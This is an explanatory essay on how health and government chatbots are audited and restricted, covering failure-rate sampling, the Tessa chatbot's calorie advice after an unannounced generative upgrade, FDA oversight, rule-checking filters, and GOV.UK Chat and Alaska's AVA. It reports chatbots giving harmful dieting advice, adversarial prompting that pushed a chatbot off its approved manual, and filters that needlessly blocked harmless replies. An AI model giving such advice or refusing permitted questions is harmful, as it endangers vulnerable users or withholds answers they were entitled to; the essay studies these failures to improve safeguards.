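A developer has to decide whether a chatbot is safe before anyone uses it, but grading real answers takes months. Experts can read a selection system's whole library in advance, which takes about 100 hours for 2,000 entries at three minutes each. With a system that writes freely, they can only read a sample of its output and estimate how safe the rest is.

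### What a clean sample proves

Woebot's trial gives a sample to work with, because the study team found no breaches of its rules in the generative version's 2,207 replies.

A clean sample does not mean that the failure rate is zero. If each reply breaks a rule with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n replies are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

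(1 − p)^2207 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.00136, or about 0.14%.

If reviewers find no failures in a sample of replies, dividing 3 by the number of replies gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. For Woebot, that limit is 0.14%, or about 1,360 failures in a million replies, though the true rate may be far lower. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 replies without finding a failure. At 30 seconds each, that would take 2,500 hours, 25 times as long as reading the library.

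The calculation also treats the replies as independent, but they came from only 81 people, and one conversation can produce several failures. Campellone and colleagues noted four replies that were undesirable but broke no rule. Three of them occurred in a single session, when Woebot replied in Spanish to a user who had written in Spanish. If each person counts as one observation, finding no failures among 81 people is still consistent with up to 3.6% of users encountering one within two weeks.

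The fourth reply went to someone who had said only that they felt hungover. Woebot answered that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reviewers passed this reply because no rule covered it. The 0.14% limit therefore applies only to failures that someone had thought to define, and it holds only if future use resembles the trial, which excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year. A new model, a new prompt or a different group of users requires a new sample.

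### Sampling the choices of a selection system

Reviewers also have to sample pairs of messages and replies, because reading the library does not show how the software will match entries to messages. By the same formula, if they read 2,207 pairs and find no bad match, up to 0.14% of future matches could still be bad.

A library lets reviewers know in advance which texts could do harm if they reached the wrong person. Suppose experts mark 100 of the 2,000 entries as dangerous, for example because they contain doses, and the system uses these entries for 2% of its replies. A random sample of 3,000 replies would include only about 60 that used a marked entry. If reviewers found no mistakes in those 60, the upper limit on the error rate for marked entries would be about 5%. If they instead read 3,000 replies that all used a marked entry and found no mistakes, the limit would fall to 0.1%.

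That sample would miss harmless-looking entries sent in reply to alarming messages. For example, the scripted version of Tessa praised a user whose eating goal was "Don't eat". Reviewers therefore need a second sample, drawn from messages that mention self-harm, starvation or other dangers. Software has to find those messages, and it will overlook some.

### How Tessa came to give dieting advice

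Approval and auditing before release protect users only if the system still uses the library the experts read. Tessa's users lost that protection in 2022, and the charity that offered the chatbot says it did not know about the change.

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) paid researchers to develop the chatbot Tessa and put it on its website in February 2022. The company Cass ran the software. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the research team, said the version they tested could use only prewritten responses and "couldn't go off the rails", according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

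In 2022, Cass, the company that ran the chatbot Tessa for the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), added an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI to write new answers. The feature was part of what Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called a "systems upgrade". In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa went on to tell her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took the chatbot down less than 24 hours after receiving her screenshots.

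Rauws said that NEDA's contract covered the change. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said that nobody had told the charity about it and that the charity would not have approved it. The public statements do not settle who was right, and they show that neither side could establish much at first. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, Thompson says the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming" and quotes Rauws as still trying to find out how "a closed system" had delivered such content.

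In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders organisation, had already reported that Tessa told her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones such as chips. Cass removed the text, which Rauws later said had been part of the script. Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said that NEDA had complained in early 2023 about an answer from the generative feature, and that Cass had dealt with it. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant.

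### Versions, logs and approvals

A few ordinary records would have exposed the upgrade within a day or two. To record exactly which version of the library was approved, the developer numbers each approved release and has a program compute its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single letter. Anyone with the approved copy can recompute the hash and check whether the live library is identical.

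For every reply, the system also logs the library version, the entry number and the exact text sent. Each night, a program compares each text with its entry. A generated reply matches no entry, so it would trigger an alarm even if the software had logged it under a false entry number. The charity needs its own copy of the log, because a vendor that considers an upgrade harmless has little reason to check for problems.

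Finally, someone has to approve every change, including changes to the software. Cass could have added its feature without changing Tessa's script, so requiring experts to approve each new entry would not have been enough. The charity would have to sign off on each release before it went live. A contract clause that allows upgrades in general would not count as approval, since nobody can review a feature that does not exist yet.

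| Control | The dieting advice of May 2023 | The snack advice of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed library version | The text is missing from the approved version | A search shows whether the text was in the script, and since when |
| Log of entries used | The reply matches no entry | If scripted, the log gives the entry, and the library's records name its author and approver |
| Approval of every change | NEDA has to accept or reject the generative feature before release | Experts read the line before any user does |

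Logs of health conversations are sensitive. Rauws declined to describe the early 2023 incident because doing so would reveal a user's data. A selection system largely avoids this problem because auditors can check the entry number and the text sent without seeing what the user wrote. Auditors of a generative system also need to see the conversation, because a reply often makes no sense without the question, and the reply itself may repeat personal details.

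The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already expects controls of this kind. In December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, an app that helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. According to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, a language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm works out the dose from a plan set by the patient's doctor. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not mention, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

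The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists five categories of change that UpDoc may make without a new application, such as adding a language or a newly approved insulin. Each change must pass every automated test and leave the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. The company must also tell users about changes and keep a full audit trail. The clearance letter (FDA, 2025) requires a new application for any change outside this plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Adding free text generation to a device cleared on these terms would very probably require a new application.

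UpDoc's doctors can approve the dosing rules completely, but they cannot approve in advance how the model will interpret what each patient reports. If the model records a glucose reading of 180 as 118, the algorithm will follow the approved rules but compute the dose from the wrong number. The FDA's evidence consisted of software documentation and usability tests and included no clinical study.

Developers of generative systems also need to record the model's version, and many rent their model from another company that may update it. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, recommends that developers agree with the model's supplier on a fixed version and on notice of changes. Its author has also proposed rerunning a standard test every night to catch unannounced changes.

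### Approving rules in place of texts

If experts cannot read every reply, they can approve a list of conditions and have software check that each reply meets them before the user sees it. The list may be short enough for experts to read and debate in full, and the model can still produce any reply that meets the conditions.

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built such a system for mental health chatbots. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and finalised four rules:

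- In a crisis or a conversation about self-harm, the reply must include a recognised crisis resource, such as 988, the US crisis line.
- If the person's condition is of at least moderate severity, the reply must refer them to a licensed professional.
- The reply must never give a dose or instructions for taking a medicine that it names.
- In a conversation about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give a numerical target or affirm the behaviour.

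The last rule would have covered Tessa's calorie targets, provided the software recognised that the conversation was about disordered eating.

To apply the rules, a language model (here Llama-3.3-70B, from 2024) answers sixteen questions about the message and the reply, such as whether the person mentions a means of suicide. A text search overrides the model's answer to the question of whether the reply contains 988 or 911. The software then goes through the rules one by one and either passes the reply, adds a line recommending professional help, or replaces the reply with a fallback message.

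A program checked the rules against all 393,216 valid combinations of answers. It also proved seven properties, including that disordered eating alone does not trigger the self-harm condition for a crisis resource. In this respect, a set of rules is as open to inspection as a library. But the proof takes the sixteen answers as given, and a model supplies fifteen of them. If the model wrongly answers that a message contains no sign of crisis, the software will still apply the rules to that answer.

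Lyu and colleagues compared this method with giving the same model the rules and asking it to judge each reply directly. The two methods reached the same outcome in only 104 of 294 conversations (35%).

| Result | Rules applied to extracted facts | Model judging directly |
|---|---|---|
| Demanded a crisis resource although the reply contained 988 or 911 | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| False alarms about a missing crisis resource | 39 of 81 (48%) | 23 of 81 (28%) |
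| Missing crisis resources overlooked | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Replies blocked in a set of harmless conversations | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

The zero follows from the text search, which the direct judge did not have. The judge's 55 errors are still surprising, because the same model detected a crisis resource in 54 of those replies when the researchers asked only whether one was present. It could recognise the resource but did not apply the rule correctly. On the other measures, the direct judge did as well or better.

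Blocking was also sensitive to small revisions. After the clinicians settled some open issues, the team updated the rules and reworded the questions the model answers. On 500 borderline health prompts, the share of replies that the software blocked rose from 6% to 16%. The new rules accounted for only six of the 50 extra blocks. Most of the others occurred because the model's answers about whether some people were in acute distress became uncertain, and the software treats every uncertain answer as the more dangerous one.

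That policy left only 56 of the 500 replies unchanged, added a line recommending professional help to 364, and blocked the other 80. Treating uncertain answers as harmless would have reduced the blocked replies to 24, but might miss real crises. Sending every uncertain case to a person would have required 431 human reviews. Ordinary conversations would probably cause fewer problems, because the test used prompts chosen to provoke needless refusals. Lyu and colleagues still conclude that the system is not ready for users.

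They could at least trace the extra blocks to one reworded question within a few steps, which a developer could not have done with a judge that outputs only verdicts. This makes errors easier to repair, but there is no evidence in the study that the rules make replies safer.

### A filter that enforces an approved manual

Rules can also require a chatbot to stay within approved content. In *Prompt Engineering a Schizophrenia Chatbot*, Waaler, Hussain and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a 12,000-word patient manual divided into 28 sections. Every statement had to restate the manual or follow from it, except that the chatbot could add basic, uncontroversial facts if it said that the manual did not support them and urged the user to verify them.

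Other copies of the model enforced these rules. GPT-3.5 screened each reply, and GPT-4 examined any that GPT-3.5 flagged. If GPT-4 confirmed a serious violation, another copy rewrote the reply, and the chatbot received a warning about the rule it had broken.

To test the filter in May 2024, the researchers talked to the chatbot until it began to stray from its role. GPT-4 then took over as the user and prompted it for detailed advice on diet, social skills or activism. This produced 36 replies with the filter and 36 without. Three raters from the university's computer science department scored each reply from 0 to 4 for how well it kept to the manual or disclosed that it had not.

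With the filter, 29 of 36 replies (80.6%) scored at least 3, compared with 3 of 36 (8.3%) without it. The paper's abstract gives 67.0% and 8.7%, but the published scores support 80.6%. The filter also helped the chatbot return to full marks after each early lapse, whereas every conversation without it ended in low scores.

Six of the filtered replies still scored zero, meaning they gave unsupported advice without admitting it or changing the subject. The setting was deliberately hostile, so real users would probably see fewer such replies. But one of the researchers wrote the filter's prompts, tuned them on similar situations and designed the test, which would tend to make the filter look more effective than it is.

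Waaler and colleagues attribute some of the misses to the rules themselves. The manual advises a healthy diet without defining one, so it is unclear whether the model may tell a user that vegetables would help. A strict reading rules out that answer, but a lenient one lets the model decide what counts as common sense. The filter's models sometimes accepted advice to start a social media campaign against stigma, on the grounds that the manual encourages patients to challenge stigma. The team suggests making the manual's wording more explicit, with a sentence such as "Do not internalize social stigma".

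Experts who approve a text for a chatbot have to consider both whether it is true and what a model could infer from it. They may also need to add instructions, such as telling the chatbot to ask the patient before presenting a distressing paragraph. For questions such as "Should I quit my medication?", Waaler and colleagues propose a stricter filter that lets the chatbot do little more than recite the manual.

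### Keeping a library correct

Experts approve a text as it stands on the day they read it, and it can later become outdated. The German guideline chatbots gave outdated advice about JAK inhibitors because their source was out of date, and checking their answers against that source could not have detected the problem.

Suppose 10% of a library's 2,000 entries become outdated each year, at a steady rate. If experts reread everything once a year, the number of outdated entries rises from zero to 200 between reviews and averages about 100. Monthly reviews would cut the average to about eight, but would take 1,200 hours a year instead of 100. A faster method is to record the source behind each entry. When a guideline changes, software lists the entries that depend on it. Experts then reread about 200 entries a year, which takes ten hours, although someone also has to monitor the sources.

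An expiry date on each entry protects against changes that nobody notices. After that date, the system stops using the entry until an expert renews it. This replaces a possibly wrong answer with a refusal, so expiry dates suit doses better than descriptions of anatomy.

Some texts are already wrong when they are approved. If Rauws is right that the snack advice was in Tessa's script, then a closed library contained a text that specialists considered harmful. Ostroff said that for someone with an eating disorder it made no difference whether such language was scripted or generated. It does matter for repair, because deleting a scripted entry stops the error for everyone, and a log shows who received it. CataractBot's developers could use such a log to contact the three people who were given a wrong hospital phone number.

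Experts also disagree about what to approve. The two clinicians in Lyu and colleagues' study rated the same 94 messages. They agreed on whether a crisis resource was needed for 80 messages, and on the exact severity for 59. The team had to choose between their ratings for 52 messages, and used those of the more experienced clinician. The rules therefore largely reflect one person's judgement wherever the two differed. A library has the same weakness if a single expert approves each entry, and the weakness is harder to notice because nobody records a second opinion. Having two experts read every entry doubles the reviewing work, but their disagreements would show which entries need a closer look.

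Writing the content takes more work than rereading it. Woebot Health said that its writers composed every line of the scripted Woebot and its clinicians reviewed them. For clinical programmes, the company also had the whole conversation rated on how closely it resembled good treatment. This rating matters because an exercise can be poor even when experts have approved every line.

### How regulators treat scripted and generative software

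The FDA has no separate rules for the two kinds of software and looks instead at whether a product is meant to diagnose, treat or prevent a condition. In an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asked how to evaluate generative products, but the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported in November that the agency was still planning its policy. Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal rules could take months or years.

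Under the paper's approach, a function's risk rating would depend on how strongly it directs the user and how much harm a wrong output could do. In Innolitics' summary of the FDA's examples, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while telling a patient how to adjust insulin is high risk. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the rating. A fixed script about insulin could therefore need more evidence than a model that writes freely about rashes.

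According to DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the FDA says that testing methods designed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices. It considers it unreasonable to test every conceivable input, and compares the problem to licensing doctors, who are not examined on every case they will see. A device would go through a standard set of tests and then be tried with real or simulated patients. The tests would penalise needless refusals as well as unsafe answers, so a developer could not pass by making a system that declines most questions.

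The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, with clinicians regularly reviewing sampled outputs. Innolitics strongly favours this exchange, which would save its clients money before launch. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has proposed similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them. The sampling formula supports part of the case for monitoring, because a service with many users soon produces far more replies than any trial, but those users bear the risk of the failures that monitoring uncovers.

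In November 2025, an FDA advisory committee discussed a hypothetical generative therapy device for depression. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), members were more comfortable with its use for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. They considered waiting lists a poor control for trials and wanted monitoring to continue after release.

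Moen (2026) reports in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a page from a company that sells a mental health app, that none of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices as of late September 2026 was a generative product for a mental health condition. According to MedTech Dive, a pilot programme offers another route by letting some companies collect real-world data without prior authorisation. These include Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

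Other products may need no authorisation. Covington points out that the discussion paper does not settle which generative functions count as medical devices. In 2024, the diabetes company Dexcom added a generative feature that gives wellness recommendations to users of an over-the-counter glucose sensor, and said the addition did not require an application. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a regulator will review an upgrade like Tessa's.

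Illinois banned AI-provided therapy in August 2025, and Rhode Island followed in June 2026, according to Steptoe. Shastri (2025) reported in *People are talking to this AI startup’s cartoon panda* that developers, policymakers and mental health advocates found the patchwork of state laws inadequate. Developers of scripted chatbots have to check how each law defines AI, because expert approval of every reply does not necessarily exempt them.

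### Why Woebot closed

Woebot Health launched its chatbot in 2017. In 2021, the FDA gave a related product for postpartum depression "breakthrough" status, which is meant to speed up development and review but does not authorise sale. In April 2025, the company announced that it would retire the app on 30 June, as HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reports.

Founder Alison Darcy blamed the therapy chatbot's shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, according to *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025). In STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025), she also says that AI is moving faster than the agency can regulate it. This is her own explanation, and other business pressures may have contributed.

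Woebot's scripted text was about as easy to audit as a chatbot's text can be, but the company still faced the expense of seeking authorisation. Clinicians can read a script and establish that it contains no dangerous advice. To find out whether it relieves depression, a company has to pay for trials, regardless of whether people or a model wrote the words.

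## Deciding when the limits are worth their cost

Approving a library costs the developer money, and users lose the answers that the system cannot give. Whether the limits are worthwhile depends mainly on how much harm a wrong answer does. A short calculation gives the level of harm at which they become worthwhile.

### A break-even formula

Let a right answer be worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −H. An H of 5 means that one wrong answer cancels the benefit of five right ones. The limited system answers a share c of all questions and gets a share a of those answers wrong. The open system answers everything and gets a share b wrong. Their average values per question are:

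- limited: c(1 − a) − caH
- open: (1 − b) − bH

The limited system is better when its value is higher, which happens when

H > [(1 − b) − c(1 − a)] / (b − ca), provided that b > ca.

The numerator is the share of right answers that the limits eliminate, and the denominator is the share of wrong answers that they prevent. If b is no larger than ca, the limits prevent no errors, and the limited system cannot be the better choice at any value of H.

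The table works through two cases. The first uses Nishisako and colleagues' results for GPT-4 in 2024, with and without the limit to approved cancer pages (c = 0.355, a = 0, b = 0.371). The second is a hypothetical stronger model. Its coverage of 0.81 matches UpToDate Expert AI, which declined 19 of 100 hospital queries, but its error rates (a = 0.002, b = 0.01) are invented.

| | Cancer questions, GPT-4 | Stronger model |
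|---|---|---|
| Questions | 62 | 1,000 |
| Right answers, limited and open | 22 and 39 | 808.4 and 990 |
| Wrong answers, limited and open | 0 and 23 | 1.6 and 10 |
| Right answers lost through the limits | 17 | 181.6 |
| Wrong answers prevented by the limits | 23 | 8.4 |
| Break-even H | 0.74 | 22 |

In the cancer experiment, the limits were worthwhile even if a wrong answer did only three-quarters as much harm as a right answer did good. This counts every answer without a hallucination as right, including some that the researchers classed as unclear. With the stronger model, a wrong answer would have to do 22 times as much harm as a right answer did good for the limits to be worthwhile.

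The figure of 0.74 combines two different results. On the 31 questions that the approved pages covered, the limited chatbot was better at any H, because it gave more right answers than unrestricted GPT-4 and no wrong ones. On the other 31 questions, it gave no answers, while GPT-4 gave 20 right and 11 wrong, so refusing was better only if H was above 1.8. At an H of 1, the best system would have used the approved pages where they had an answer and let GPT-4 answer the rest.

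### Why better models raise the threshold

If the limited system makes no errors, the formula reduces to (1 − c)/b − 1. The threshold then depends only on the limited system's refusal rate and the open system's error rate:

| Limited system's coverage | Open system wrong 10% of the time | Wrong 1% | Wrong 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 49 | 499 |
| 80% | 1 | 19 | 199 |
| 95% | Limits always better | 4 | 49 |

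As the unrestricted model improves, the limits prevent fewer errors but block at least as many right answers as before, so more right answers are lost for each error prevented.

Better models also make fewer mistakes inside the limits. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* describes Beagle Plus, a legal chatbot in British Columbia that retrieves passages from a database of legal information. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% when its developers replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o. But the threshold would still double to about 44 if both error rates in the stronger-model case fell by half. Widening coverage, c, from 0.81 to 0.95 would instead lower the threshold from 22 to about 5.

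Neither system is worth running if H is high enough. With the stronger model, the open system does more harm than good once H passes 99, and the limited system does once H passes 499.

### What the formula leaves out

A refusal is worth 0 only if the person then does nothing. Many people will ask another chatbot, and the threshold then depends on how good that chatbot is. Suppose, as before, that 60% of refused users look elsewhere. If they find a system as good as the open one, they recover much of the value they lost by being refused, and the threshold for the stronger model falls from 22 to about 9.5. If 20% of them instead find a wrong answer and believe it, the limited system can never be the better choice, because refusals would lead to wrong answers for 2.3% of all questions, compared with 1% for the open system.

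People could realistically get a bad answer elsewhere. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) quotes an example from the UK's Department for Business and Trade. Someone asked Google what it costs to set up a charity, and the AI summary gave the cost as £40 by post or £13 online. The department gives the actual fees for incorporating a company as £124 and £100.

Checking also takes time. Suppose the time needed to check a quoted answer is worth 5% of the value of a right answer, and a freely written answer takes three times as long to check. If every reader checked, the threshold for the stronger model would fall from 22 to about 9. But readers who check also catch some errors, which makes the open system's mistakes less harmful, and most readers don't check.

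The organisation that chooses H may not be the one that suffers the harm. LITRG, a group that explains tax to people on low incomes, notes in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) that taxpayers remain responsible for following the rules when they use an official chatbot. A provider that considers only its own legal liability could therefore set H much too low. It could also set H too high, because a wrong answer can lead to a lawsuit and a refusal rarely does.

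Finally, the formula counts each error separately, although repeating the same error can do more harm. If a hospital's chatbot gives 50 patients the same wrong instruction about fasting before surgery, the hospital may have to postpone a whole day's operations, which is worse than 50 unrelated errors spread over a year. Either a faulty library entry or an error that an open model learned in training can cause this.

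### Routing questions by their stakes

H varies far more between questions than between services. A wrong answer about stopping a medicine can put someone in hospital, but one about the benefits of walking will rarely hurt anyone. A developer can have software classify each message, recite approved text when the stakes are high, and let the model write freely when they are low. Waaler and colleagues similarly let their schizophrenia chatbot go beyond its manual for harmless advice, such as that a walk might improve someone's mood.

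Take the stronger model again, and suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions have an H of 200 and the other 950 have an H of 1. The average H is about 11, below the threshold of 22, so a developer who had to choose one system for everything would choose the open one. Routing does better than either:

| Total value | Open for everything | Limited for everything | Routed by stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 high-stakes questions | −50.5 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
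| 950 other questions | 931.0 | 766.4 | 931.0 |
| All questions | 880.5 | 790.6 | 955.2 |

This assumes that the software never misclassifies a question. If it misses one high-stakes question in 50, the total falls only from 955.2 to 953.7, so routing is still clearly worthwhile on average. But the developer can no longer promise that every answer about stopping a medicine is text doctors approved. In a service with a million questions a year, 1,000 high-stakes questions would get an answer no expert had seen.

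The overlooked questions are also likely to be the difficult ones. "Can I go for long walks instead of taking my tablets?" looks like a question about exercise, and a model may well make more mistakes on such messages than its average error rate suggests. Checking the draft reply as well would help, for example by switching to approved text whenever the draft names a medicine. That check would still miss "Yes, walking works just as well for many people," which names no medicine.

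A classifier that is too cautious causes needless refusals. If it sends 3% of the 950 low-stakes questions to the library, and the library covers half of those, about 14 people in every 1,000 are refused an answer they could safely have received.

### Matching the design to the setting

Worledge and colleagues also concluded that no single design suits every use. Their advice depends on the stakes and on whether the reader can use the source text as it is.

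| Setting | Recommended design | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes, usable text scattered over many sources | Selection or quotation | Finding legal documents for lawyers, or case histories for doctors |
| Low stakes, text needs reworking | Open generation | Slogans, gift ideas, help with grammar |
| High stakes, text needs reworking | Paraphrase or entailed rewriting | Turning a consultation into medical notes, or explaining a contract to a layperson |

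Lawyers can manage with quotations because they make the legal argument themselves and mainly need to find the right passages. They can be fined or lose their licence if they cite an invented source. A patient who wants to understand a medical record can't use a quotation full of abbreviations, so someone or something has to reword it.

Worledge and colleagues thought the hardest tasks were high-stakes ones that require rewording. None of the designs they tested with GPT-4 in 2024 was both very useful and easy to verify, and they wrote that experts still had to verify the output for these tasks. This advice is hard to follow in a public chatbot, where no expert reads the answer before the user does.

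Selecting from expert-approved text suits common questions, such as whether to stop a medicine, because experts can approve plain-language answers in advance. They can't do this for questions about a contract or medical record that the user has just received.

### GOV.UK Chat

The UK's Government Digital Service faced this choice with GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot meant to answer questions about almost everything the government does. It built the first prototype in July 2023 and later moved to Anthropic's Claude models. The developers limited the chatbot's sources to the roughly 80,000 pages of guidance published on GOV.UK. The model writes the answers itself, with instructions to base them on that guidance.

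In the Government Digital Service's chatbot, a language model first sorts each message by type, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that the guidance can answer, then picks a response strategy from a fixed set. One filter blocks inappropriate questions before the model answers, and another checks the answer afterwards. Across two pilots, the Service counted 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into a harmful or inappropriate reply, and says its safeguards stopped all of them.

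Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% in the latest figure, published in March 2026. Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers. In the app pilot, 73% of those surveyed found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, but these figures appear to come from only 45 responses.

With an answer rate of 88% and an error rate of 10%, GOV.UK Chat has a low break-even threshold. The Government Digital Service says the chatbot scores higher than popular consumer assistants on questions about government, but does not say by how much. If those assistants were wrong 12% of the time, the limits would be worthwhile for any H above 2.8. If they were wrong 20% of the time, an H of 0.1 would be enough. However, at a 10% error rate, the chatbot does more harm than good on questions where H is above 9, unless users check its answers.

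Some tax questions may well be in that range. When LITRG tested the chatbot in May 2026, it asked whether someone who gave a house to their sister would owe capital gains tax. The chatbot said no, but tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due. LITRG also asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay their winter fuel payment. The chatbot again began with a confident "No", which is right only if the person's total income is below £35,000, though it then suggested checking this. It handled a question about £5,000 of bank interest well. LITRG's impression was that accuracy on tax was below 90%, but its sample was small.

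The government decided to release the chatbot anyway. It appeared in the GOV.UK app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and officially launched on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users that month, and that they could choose whether to turn the chatbot on. The chatbot does not try to give advice, and every answer links to its source. In August, the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called it experimental and warned of a "small, unavoidable risk of inaccuracy". An error in one of every ten answers is not a small risk, although many of those errors are omissions.

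### Alaska's probate assistant

Alaska's courts set a much stricter standard for a much narrower subject. Their Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) answers questions about probate, the court process for transferring a dead person's property. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, said AVA had to be "100% accurate" because a wrong answer could seriously harm a family or an estate, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026).

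The developers turned common questions from official sources into question-and-answer pairs, and legal experts vetted each one. A model still wrote the replies, and it did not always keep to this material. When the team asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, but the state has no law school. AVA also inferred incorrect legal principles during early tests.

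The team wrote 91 test questions, but running them and having people review the answers took too long, so it cut the list to 16, according to NBC News, or 15, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. The shorter list mixed basic questions with complicated ones and some that AVA had previously got wrong. Such a list is useful for noticing when an update breaks something, but it can't show that a chatbot is close to 100% accurate. Even if AVA answered all 16 correctly, and they were a random sample of what people ask, its error rate could still be as high as 17%. With 91 correct answers, the upper limit would be about 3%. None of these accounts gives an accuracy rate for AVA.

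The project was planned for three months but took well over a year, and the court released AVA in January 2026 with a smaller goal. Marz had wanted it to do what the court's self-help centre staff do, but said the team was not confident it could, because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* tells users that the chatbot provides information from the court's web pages, cannot tell them what to do in their case, and may make mistakes. It urges them to check each answer against the linked pages. The court keeps transcripts and may ask outside organisations to audit them.

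Selection would have been impractical for GOV.UK Chat, because nobody could write and maintain an answer to every question users might ask about 80,000 pages. It was realistic for AVA, which covers one area of law and already had vetted answers. A system that could only return those answers would never have referred anyone to a law school that doesn't exist. It would have been worse at discussing unusual estates, but the court largely gave up on that goal anyway.

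### The case for strict limits

The best argument for strict limits is that nobody knows b for the errors that matter most. Suppose a wrong answer has an H of 1,000, and a library answers 81% of questions, all correctly. The open system is better only if fewer than about one in 5,000 of its answers are wrong. To show this, experts would have to read about 16,000 answers without finding an error, and repeat the review whenever the developer changed the model.

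Even if every approved entry is sound, the software can send the wrong one, as the eating disorder chatbot Tessa did when it answered "Don't eat" with praise. Nobody knows how often this happens, so reviewers have to estimate the rate by sampling replies.

Refusals can also do harm. If each refusal did as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold for the stronger model would double from 22 to 44. In Wu and colleagues' study of 100 medical cases, doing nothing risked severe harm in more than a third. Strict limits therefore make most sense where the system can give a safe instruction to anyone it can't help, such as "Keep taking your tablets until you have spoken to your doctor or pharmacist." Even that instruction needs exceptions, for example for someone having an allergic reaction.

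### The case for open generation

Supporters of open generation can point out that errors are becoming rarer, while every refusal leaves someone without an answer. In the stronger-model case, the limits block 22 right answers for each error they prevent. The people who lose those answers may be the ones with no expert to ask, such as a bereaved relative who can't afford a lawyer. A narrow library also doesn't guarantee better answers. In the Icelandic test, answers from approved articles were not clearly more accurate than answers from the web, and they addressed the question about half as often.

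One reply is that errors become more dangerous as they become rarer, because people stop looking for them. Suppose users catch half of all errors when a system is wrong 10% of the time, but only a tenth when it is wrong 1% of the time. Uncaught errors then fall from 5% of answers to 0.9%, which is a large improvement but smaller than the tenfold drop in total errors. The reply therefore weakens the case for open generation but does not defeat it.

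Limited systems can also use stronger models, which can match unusual messages to the right entry, reason in a hidden draft before choosing, and write new entries for experts to correct. These uses raise coverage, which lowers the threshold at which the limits are worthwhile. Comparing the latest open model with a library that nobody has extended for two years therefore makes the limits look worse than they need to be. But experts still have to read each new entry, and their time does not get cheaper as models improve.
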